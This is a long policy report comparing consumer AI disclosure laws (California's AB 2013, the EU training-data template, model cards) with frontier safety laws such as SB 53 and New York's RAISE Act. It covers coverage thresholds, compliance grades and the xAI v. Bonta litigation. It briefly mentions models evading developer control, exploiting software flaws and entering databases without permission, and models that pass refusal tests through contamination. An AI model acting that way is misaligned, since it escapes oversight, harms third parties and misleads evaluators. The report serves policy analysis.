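# Consumer AI disclosure rules as templates for frontier AI safety transparency

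## Which AI disclosure duties exist, and whom they bind

An AI disclosure duty is a company's legal obligation to give the public or a government office information about an AI system. There are two kinds. Consumer AI laws protect users, workers and creators from harms that AI products cause now, such as deception, loss of privacy and copyright infringement. Frontier laws address the risk that one of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, contributes to a disaster, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have frontier rules.

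The families of disclosure duties differ in who gets hurt and who can use the information. Someone who reads a chatbot notice (a message telling users that they are talking to an AI) can ask for a human or close the window. A novelist who reads a training-data summary (a published description of the data behind a model) may learn enough to ask for a licence fee or to sue. In both cases the reader is the person at risk. Frontier disclosures also concern risks to people who don't use the model. If a model helped to design a pathogen, the resulting pandemic would kill people who had never used that model, and no notice on a screen would have helped them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) drew a similar contrast with seat belts and cigarettes, where people can do a lot to protect themselves through their own choices. Nobody can opt out of AI's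 effects on a whole society. Those who can act on a frontier disclosure are officials, outside researchers, journalists and the firms that build products on the model.

The families overlap. Training data matters to copyright holders, but it also matters for security if someone has poisoned it. The split between present and future harm is also less clean than it was. In mid-2025, the evidence was solid for scams, bias and privacy violations, but still only growing for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. By November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, had described models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

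Duties this varied are easier to compare by asking who must disclose, to whom, what they must disclose, who checks it, and what happens if the disclosure is false or missing. Two laws can require the same document and still differ greatly if one is enforced through inspections and fines and the other is not. A law can also fail because of how it determines who must disclose. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning about letting companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, since many may then disclose nothing.

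### From AB 2013 to the frontier laws

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes both kinds of disclosure duty. Developers must publish a summary of the training data for every general-purpose model on the EU market. Other information, including how developers reduce risk, goes only to authorities and to firms further down the supply chain.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2013, which makes developers of generative AI publish summaries of their training data, and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that went far beyond disclosure. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols and a working shutdown switch before they began training, and an outside auditor to assess their compliance. It would also have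 barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Penalties for a first offence ran up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on evidence, and he commissioned a group of academics to do the groundwork. Their California Report came out on 17 June 2025.

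Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, included some of the group's recommendations in a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency. Large developers must publish a safety framework (their own rules for judging whether a model is dangerous and for responding if it is) and a model report with each new model, but they don't need official approval to release one.

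New York's frontier AI law ended up nearly the same as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, lawmakers removed the original act's requirement for a yearly independent audit and its ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also copied California's main definitions almost word for word. Illinois legislators were considering a frontier bill with yearly outside audits in 2025, and Ziosi now lists Illinois and New York as states with frameworks that SB 53 inspired.

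The five questions bring out the differences that remain between the two state laws with the most detail in common:

| Question | SB 53 (California) | Amended RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose? | Frontier developers, with heavier duties on large ones | The same two tiers, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; in-state universities doing research are exempt |
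| To whom? | The public; the state Office of Emergency Services for incidents and for risks from internal use | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What? | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days, summaries of internal-use risk | The same documents, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus a statement of ownership |
| Who checks? | No required audit; the Attorney General can sue, and the law protects certain whistleblowers | No required audit; the new office can write further rules; no whistleblower section specific to frontier AI |
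| What follows? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

### Why the California report chose transparency

SB 1047 had relied on audits, shutdown switches and a ban on dangerous releases, so transparency was not the obvious choice after it. Bommasani and colleagues started from the "evidence dilemma" described by an international panel of AI scientists. Rules written early, on thin evidence, may turn out useless, but waiting may leave society unprepared. A disclosure duty mainly produces evidence, so legislators can adopt it early, before they agree on how large the risk is.

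Public information was also scarce. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public, gave them an average of 34% on training data, 31% on measures against risk and 15% on the effects of their models once in use. Developers knew far more than outsiders. Their internal files already contained much of what a law might require, so the working group expected publication to be only a small burden. American constitutional law also favored this kind of disclosure, because courts are more likely to uphold compelled disclosure when it is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome.

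Bommasani and colleagues drew historical lessons from consumer products, above all cigarettes. Good evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm while they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. Federal regulation in 1966 required a single line on the packet, that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. Litigation brought out a fuller record and ended in a 1998 settlement that cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the law should provide early access to companies' internal risk assessments, before a court has to compel their release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used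 this history to justify SB 53's model reports.

Over-the-counter medicines were the more positive example. Their producers follow known quality standards, make accurate health claims and warn about misuse. Buyers trust the products as a result, and producers know what the state expects of them.

The tobacco example also shows the limits of mandatory disclosure. The 1966 warning appeared on every packet and satisfied the law, but it told smokers much less than the manufacturers knew. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that transparency alone is not enough, and they discussed the concern that it can become "transparency washing", or disclosure without real change. They proposed pairing disclosure with independent verification, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. SB 53 kept whistleblower protection and incident reporting. An earlier version had also required independent audits from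 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passage.

Some commenters on the draft report thought the comparison unfair because AI companies had been publishing safety reports and system cards voluntarily. This is a reasonable objection about motive, and the working group itself declined to equate the industries' motives. The objection weakens the argument about information less, because that argument requires only that companies know more than the public and have commercial reasons to disclose selectively.

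### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 sets one threshold for models and another for companies. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

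The law places most of the burden on large developers. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic model report and report serious incidents, but the civil penalties section covers only large frontier developers. A small company that ignored its reporting duty would therefore break the law without facing the fine of up to $1 million.

Neither threshold measures how dangerous a model is. Bommasani and colleagues advised against using training computation alone, because algorithms keep getting more efficient and because the figure doesn't reflect how people use a model. It is still a practical measure, since a developer can estimate it before training starts and there are fairly settled methods for measuring it. They were even more skeptical of thresholds based on company size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. The California Chamber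 of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted that passage to legislators, arguing that the bill should be based on a model's risk rather than its developer's revenue. By then, lawmakers had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. SB 53 therefore has the weakness Newsom criticized in his veto of SB 1047, though it asks much less of the companies it covers.

California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The EU rule is more flexible. It treats a model as posing "systemic risk" by default at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, but also lets the regulator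 consider other evidence, such as test results and the number of users. A scientific panel can also flag models that fall below the threshold.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk fixes what large developers must assess and report, and it is narrower than the phrase suggests. A risk qualifies only if it is foreseeable and material, and only if the frontier model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. That harm must come from a single incident. In that incident the model must also have done at least one of these things:

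- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The harm and the conduct must occur together. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists them as alternatives, which would make the law much broader than it is. The statute excludes information that people could already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful federal government activity, harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and falls in share value.

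On a plain reading, the definition excludes a good deal of serious harm. A chatbot that contributed to hundreds of separate deaths over a year would not meet the single-incident test. The cyberattack clause would seem not to cover a hacker who steered a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, since a human was overseeing the conduct. The definition also doesn't mention bias, privacy loss or copyright infringement, so a person in California has to look to consumer AI law or older law for those.

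### Whether federal law overrides the states

Congress has not overridden any of these state laws, but several proposals would. The White House was urging it to do so in March 2026, when Cooley advised companies that the California and New York statutes would stand until Congress or the courts acted. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording plainly describes SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It might also cover AB 2013, which concerns how developers build models,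 but would be less likely to affect chatbot notices, since those are about use rather than development.

Obernolte followed on 23 July with the FRONTIER Act, a bill to replace differing state standards with uniform national ones. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill includes model cards, risk-management frameworks and independent audits, so its requirements for outside checking would go further than SB 53's. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models. Two months later, Ziosi described the federal government as still grappling with these questions and offered California's experience as evidence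 to inform its decisions.

SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it, and developers' duties to the public would then depend on the federal text. That text could require less than SB 53 does. Bommasani and colleagues describe a precedent in the history of tobacco, where weaker federal regulation displaced the states' own attempts to respond.

### Two claims about reuse

Some of the paperwork required by the frontier laws already existed in other forms. SB 53 lets a developer include its model report in a model card or a system card. A model card is a short standard document that describes what a model is, what it is for and how it performed in tests. A system card is a longer report, with safety tests, that leading labs publish alongside a model. Some claim that reusing existing templates makes frontier transparency cheaper, because companies already collect the information and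 know how to present it. Others claim that it fills frontier reports with material unrelated to catastrophic risk.

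## Training-data summaries

A training-data summary may be a paragraph or a long form, but it doesn't include the data itself. California and the European Union both require one from nearly every company that offers a frontier model to the public, so it is an obvious candidate for reuse in a safety report.

### What the two laws require

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use in California, or who changes one enough to affect how it performs. It applies to releases since the start of 2022. The law has no size threshold and no general exemption for open models, as Popular AI notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). A start-up that fine-tunes another company's model may therefore owe a summary, just as OpenAI does. Its exemptions cover systems used only for security, aircraft operation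 or federal defence.

Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own websites. A law firm's client alert, Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), lists the twelve items it has to cover:

1. where the datasets came from, or who owns them;
2. how they serve the system's purpose;
3. how many data points they hold, in ranges if the developer prefers;
4. what kinds of data points these are;
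5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they contain personal information;
8. whether they contain aggregate consumer information (data on groups of consumers, without identities);
9. whether the developer cleaned or altered the data, and why;
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues;
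11. when it first used the datasets;
12. whether it used synthetic data, which a computer generates.

Half of these are yes-or-no questions, and the statute doesn't define how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. This vagueness was a compromise. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, 2026) traces the bill through the legislature. An early version required "a description" of the data. The argument was that Californians could not choose sensibly between AI products without one. Industry groups objected that key terms were unclear and that publication would expose trade secrets. Lawmakers then changed the wording to "a high-level summary", accepted ranges in place of counts, and narrowed the bill from AI in general to generative AI.

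The EU has a standard form for training-data summaries, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (24 July 2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". For each medium (text, images, audio, video), the provider ticks one of three size bands. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The provider then ticks yes or no for each of six kinds of source: public datasets, commercial licences, other private data from third parties, its own web crawling, its users, and synthetic data. It also gives the date when it stopped acquiring data. This account comes from *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* by Maynard, who collects the filed summaries into a public dataset.

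Providers must also list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content they scraped, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). This requirement is more specific than anything in AB 2013. Open Future, a policy group, had proposed its own blueprint for the form. The Commission's AI Office adopted its categories of data source, but Open Future criticizes the form in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* for using broad ranges instead of the exact figures it had wanted.

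| | AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish? | Developers of public generative AI systems in California | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market |
| Which models? | Releases since 1 January 2022 | New models since 2 August 2025; older ones by 2 August 2027 |
| In what form? | Any form, on the developer's website | A standard form, wherever the provider posts it |
| How specific on sources? | "Sources or owners", with no set level of detail | Six yes-or-no categories and the most-scraped domains |
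| Who enforces? | No agency named; probably the Attorney General | The AI Office, since 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation, under a general consumer law | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

The penalties under these laws differ widely. AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, whose maximum penalty per violation is 1/400 of SB 53's. Under the EU AI Act, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue. The European Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

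### What companies published in California

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted AB 2013 documents, but they put different amounts of effort into them. OpenAI's document briefly addresses each of the twelve items and lists broad groups of sources, such as "publicly available data" and "data that we partner with third parties to access". On copyright, OpenAI discloses only that the datasets include data that "may be protected". One of the document's most concrete details is that OpenAI began collecting data around 2018.

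Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising tools and Pixel phones to Search, YouTube and Gemini. Google admits more directly than OpenAI does that the datasets may include copyrighted works and that some contain personal information. But readers can't tell which details apply to Gemini in particular.

Anthropic went through the twelve items one by one and, in the judgement of Shen and colleagues, gave the most detail. It disclosed that it gathers public web pages with a general-purpose crawler, whereas OpenAI did not explain how it collects such data. It also described tools for obscuring sensitive data and training methods that reduce the personal information in a model's answers. Other entries contain very little information. For example, Anthropic wrote that personal information is "incidentally" present and that its handling of public content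 follows "standard industry practice". One critic, in Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, thought the document obviously missed the spirit of the law, but also doubted that AB 2013 demands specificity in the right places.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named any datasets in its summary. Goodwin reads both summaries as attempts to satisfy the statute without revealing anything useful to competitors, and expects smaller developers to copy them. That seems likely while the Attorney General has issued no guidance on what counts as too vague.

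### Compliance with the EU template

Early compliance in Europe was poor. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, Google followed with Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral with its 3-series in December. Open Future found no proper summary for any of them. Each company's model documentation included a short passage about data, which for GPT-5 was a single sentence. All three companies had signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to publishing the summary.

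By March 2026 researchers could find summaries only from other developers. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded five of them in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and for Apertus, a Swiss public-interest model that got straight As. Microsoft's summary for Phi failed. Blankvoort and colleagues argued that if small research teams could fill in the form, rich companies could too. They suspected the leading labs of exploiting the year in which the duty existed but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

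The timing of what followed fits that suspicion. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. On 24 August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A summary for GPT-6 Astra followed on 2 September.

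The most complete count is *GPAI Training Transparency*, by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The lab has found 80 summaries and lists 46 models that appear to need one but for which it found none. Fourteen of these models are from Google, and the others include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The list is preliminary, and the lab may have missed some summaries because there is no official registry.

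The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness, on a scale from A+ to F:

| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
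| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |

Enforcement seems to have got the leading labs to file summaries, but the summaries are not yet very informative. The lab reports that the AI Office is looking into them.

The form is partly to blame. Everyone ticks "publicly available datasets", which can mean anything from a curated research collection to the open web. The size bands have also become outdated quickly. In a comparison of eleven models, Maynard found six in the top band for text and none in the lowest, with a three-billion-parameter open model in the same band as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Providers tick the same box whether they licensed one dataset or nearly everything, and nobody audits the answers. The entry on user data may be the most revealing, since OpenAI and Meta tick yes and several open developers tick no.

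### Three gaps between disclosure and its purpose

Shen and colleagues think better-completed forms would not solve the problem, because many goals of data transparency require access to the data, which no summary provides. They sort disclosures into two levels. Level 1, the only level AB 2013 requires, is documentation, which may describe the dataset (1a) or its supply chain, such as licences, vendors and the people who labelled the data (1b). Level 2 is access to the data. Membership access (2a) lets an outsider submit a document and learn whether it was in the training set, subset access (2b) opens part of the data, and full access (2c) opens all of it.

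Researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used dataset behind an early text-to-image model, as Whitmer and Rashkovich recount in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026). They found it because they could inspect the dataset itself. A summary listing "images from the public web" would have been accurate but would not have revealed the material.

The *specification gap* is a mismatch between what a law is for and what it makes companies disclose. For example, a novelist may want to know whether a company trained on her book. Under item 5 of AB 2013, she learns only that the datasets may include copyrighted work, not whether they include hers. To find out, she needs membership access, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that mandates it. Even that would leave some doubt, because a language model can reproduce a passage from her book word for word even if the passage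 never appeared in its training data.

The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what the law requires and what happens to a company that ignores it. Suppose a developer has trained on a collection of pirated books. If it names the collection, authors can sue for copyright infringement. If it writes "publicly available data" instead, it risks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation, and only if someone finds out, which is hard with access to the model alone. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties, and they must show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally choose not to comply. California's Justice Department has since requested money to monitor and enforce the law, so public enforcement may get stronger.

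An *impact gap* exists when an accurate, enforced disclosure changes nobody's behaviour. For example, a newspaper that refuses to buy any model trained on copyrighted journalism may read every summary and find that all the models that write news well were trained on such work. With no alternative on the market, its refusal puts no pressure on anyone. Shen and colleagues want disclosures that journalists, academics and nonprofits can interpret for everyone else. Their evidence on the impact gap comes mostly from other industries, including food labelling, because AB 2013 had only just taken effect when they wrote. It is weaker than their argument about specification, which follows from the text of the laws.

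These gaps help explain the lab's grades. The companies at the bottom are able to complete the form, but they have more to lose from precise answers than the open developers at the top do. Open Future suggests that the big developers also want to avoid drawing attention to the fact that they all trained on much the same public data.

### *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

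The trade-secret argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without paying for it. The Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. xAI argues that its choice of datasets is valuable because rivals don't know it, and that publication would destroy that value. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that much depends on whether a company could reasonably expect secrecy when it developed the information. xAI's case is strongest on this point because AB 2013 covers models from 2022, when no developer could have known that a disclosure duty was coming.

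xAI first has to show that the law requires it to reveal a secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all complied in general terms, and xAI did so "without apparent harm to its business", according to a brief summarised by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project. District Judge Jesus Bernal took a similar view in early March 2026, when he declined to suspend the law while the case proceeds. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, he accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown its own data or methods to be unusually sensitive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI has since replied that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect.

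California's lawyers stress that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions. The less detail the law requires, the weaker xAI's trade-secret claim is, but the lack of detail also makes the summaries nearly useless to the novelist. If the Attorney General later insisted on named datasets, the summaries would be more useful and xAI's claim would be stronger.

The speech argument matters more for other laws. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it, and courts apply tests of varying strictness. Under *strict scrutiny*, the state must show a compelling interest and a rule that fits it tightly. *Intermediate scrutiny* is easier to satisfy, but the state must still defend its interest in the information. *Rational basis* review, the most lenient test, applies to some purely factual commercial disclosures under the Supreme Court case *Zauderer*.

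xAI wants strict scrutiny. It argues that the exemptions make AB 2013 discriminate by content, and that the law grew partly out of concern about bias in AI, a politically controversial subject. It also wants courts to confine *Zauderer* to rules against deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj finds the point about exemptions weak, since exempting defence systems favours no viewpoint, and observes that the statute requires no report on bias. California's own brief does claim that the summaries help people see where biases might come from, which gives xAI a little to work with.

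The state mainly answers that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", facts that help a consumer choose between products, as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, likewise argues for a relaxed test where a law helps accurate product information circulate. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found xAI unlikely to win.

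xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard argument on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the case in his own court, and the duty to publish remains in force. Since the appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, a win for California would leave the constitutional questions open.

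### Which objections would reach frontier disclosures

The trade-secret claim applies poorly to SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and keeps them out of the state's public reports. Sokhansanj calls these provisions a safety valve, while conceding that they may reduce transparency somewhat. A developer could still argue over a particular redaction, but it would struggle to claim that a safety framework or a model report forces it to reveal its secrets. The complaint about changed expectations is also much weaker, because SB 53 does not require reports on models from years before it passed.

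A vagueness claim concerns the wording of one statute, so a court that found "high-level summary" too unclear would not be ruling on SB 53, which has its own definitions and list of contents. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* also regards the property and vagueness claims as the lesser danger to other AI laws.

xAI's speech claim would also apply to frontier safety laws that compel companies to publish safety frameworks and model reports. A broad ruling for xAI would give developers a ready argument against SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Whitmer and Rashkovich call such a ruling a roadmap for these challenges. They are lawyers for a group that filed a brief on California's side, so they have reason to stress the stakes, but Sokhansanj reaches much the same conclusion. The ruling would bind federal courts in California and the rest of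 the Ninth Circuit, but courts in New York and Illinois could follow or reject its reasoning.

Frontier documents may be easier to challenge in court than training-data summaries. California defends AB 2013 as a way to inform people choosing a product. Few people choose a chatbot based on its developer's plan for biological weapons risk, so the state would need to defend frontier disclosures on public safety grounds instead. Public safety is a weightier interest, but it is further from the advertising cases in which the *Zauderer* test began. If courts limited that lenient test to deceptive advertising, it would not cover frontier disclosures.

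Training-data summaries and safety frameworks also differ in content. The number of data points in a dataset is a fact, as is a model's score on a virology test. A safety framework also contains judgements, such as how much risk a company considers acceptable, and a developer could argue that these are opinions that fall outside the "purely factual" standard. A model report limited to test results would be less open to this objection than one required to include the developer's conclusions.

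Rashkovich told Transformer that the courts will probably side with California in the lawsuit. He worries more about delay, because repeated requests to suspend new laws could keep information from the public while models improve.

### What the summaries omit about catastrophic risk

Neither AB 2013 nor the EU template has an item on whether the developer removed hazardous biology from the training data. This omission matters because filtering is one way to limit the information a model can give about making a pathogen. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports AB 2013 in court, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing certain data is "probably the best safeguard" against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and that without data transparency, nobody can tell whether a company has done so.

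The second half of that argument is right, but AB 2013 does not provide what is missing. Item 9, on data cleaning and its purpose, comes closest. A developer could use it to report removing virology papers for safety reasons, but one that removed only spam and duplicates could also complete the item properly. If a summary does not mention biology, the reader can't tell whether the company filtered no biology data or did so without reporting it.

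CAIDP also offers too little support for the claim that filtering is the best safeguard. On bias, Shen and colleagues note that developers can correct a model's behaviour later in training, so the quality of the data doesn't by itself determine the quality of the model. Something similar probably holds for weapons knowledge. A filtered model with web search may still retrieve the missing information, while an unfiltered one may refuse to provide it. An entry on filtering would be most useful alongside the model's results on tests of hazardous knowledge, which training-data summaries don't include.

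Those tests depend on the training data in another way. If the training set contained the questions, or close copies of them, the model may answer from memory. Researchers call this *train-test overlap* or contamination. In a test of dangerous knowledge, overlap would tend to make a model look more capable than it is, which is an error on the cautious side. Overlap is more worrying in tests of safeguards, where it could make a model look safer than it is. A model trained on the exact requests in a refusal test may refuse them all and still help someone who words the request differently.

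In a brief in the xAI appeal, a group of AI researchers listed contamination among the things that undisclosed training data can conceal, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). But companies can comply with both laws without mentioning contamination. Shen and colleagues treat covering it as a future goal for legislation. Under their scheme, a level 1a description of how the developer screened out test questions would give basic assurance, but checking whether the training data contained a particular question would require membership access.

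Both existing forms ask for dates, which helps a little because a test written after a developer stopped collecting data can't have been part of that data. The dates help less if collection never stops, which AB 2013 allows as long as the developer discloses it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies its account of data types and quantities to that model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so an outsider may not be able to tell which release was trained on which data.

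Test writers can partly protect themselves with *canaries*, which Shen and colleagues describe as unique pieces of text planted in a dataset so that traces of them in a finished model reveal that the dataset was used. A canary in a set of biosecurity questions could expose a developer that had trained on them, even if the developer disclosed nothing. The method fails if the developer removes the canary and keeps the questions, and making canaries that survive such cleaning remains an open research problem.

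## Model cards and system cards

Training-data summaries leave out test results, which are the core of a model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference on algorithmic fairness in January 2019. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. Mitchell and colleagues were worried about models that did well on average but failed badly for particular groups of people. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and her later research showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women than on other groups. Buyers had no way to learn this before using a system. Electronic components came with datasheets describing how they performed under different conditions, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted a similar document of one or two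 pages for AI models.

### The 2019 template

A model card has nine sections:

1. model details, such as who built the model, when, and what type of model it is;
2. intended use, including uses that are out of scope;
3. factors that may change performance, such as groups of people, cameras or lighting;
4. metrics, with the reasons for choosing them;
5. evaluation data;
6. training data, in as much detail as the evaluation data if possible;
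7. quantitative analyses, with results broken down by factor;
8. ethical considerations, including risks and what the developer did about them;
9. caveats and recommendations.

The format was invented for its seventh section. One of the paper's two sample cards covers a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its *false discovery rate*, the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups. Its *false negative rate*, the share of real smiles it misses, was higher for men as a whole than for women. A single accuracy score would have hidden both problems. The other sample card compares the first and fifth versions of a model that scores online comments for toxicity. The first performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth performed much more evenly across such words.

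Mitchell and colleagues hoped model cards would reach many readers, including software developers, policymakers, and people affected by a model's output, who might use a card to seek a remedy. The last group may be the hardest to reach. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), a paper on revising the ethics section of model cards, reports a concern that such documentation suits practitioners and regulators better than the people affected.

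Two of the paper's caveats matter for frontier disclosure. A card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty, and Mitchell and colleagues doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading reports of results, so they recommended outside audits and adversarial testing too. They also meant a card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that its foreseeable benefits outweighed its risks. The card helps people use a model already judged fit for release. A frontier safety report is harder to do well because outsiders need to use it to judge whether the release decision was sound.

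### How developers filled it in

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, adopted the format and published guidelines for it. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on the site as of 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card contained:

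| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described how they built a model far more often than where it failed. A keyword search will miss some sections with unusual wording, but that could hardly explain such a wide gap. The gap was also growing, as the share of cards with a training section rose and the shares with limitations and evaluation sections fell.

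Liang and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the evaluation sections in model cards contained performance results. These results tended to be averages over a whole test set, without the breakdown by group that model cards were introduced to provide. About 85% of the environmental sections came from software that builds a model and writes part of its card automatically.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether cards affect what people do. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each took about 40 minutes and ran to roughly 600 words. The team compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card:

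effect = (change in downloads with new cards) − (change in downloads without them)

Subtracting the comparison group's change removes any trend that affected both groups, such as a general rise in traffic. Downloads increased moderately. This is some evidence that a good card attracts users, but it doesn't show that anyone understood a model's limits better.

### Where the template stops fitting

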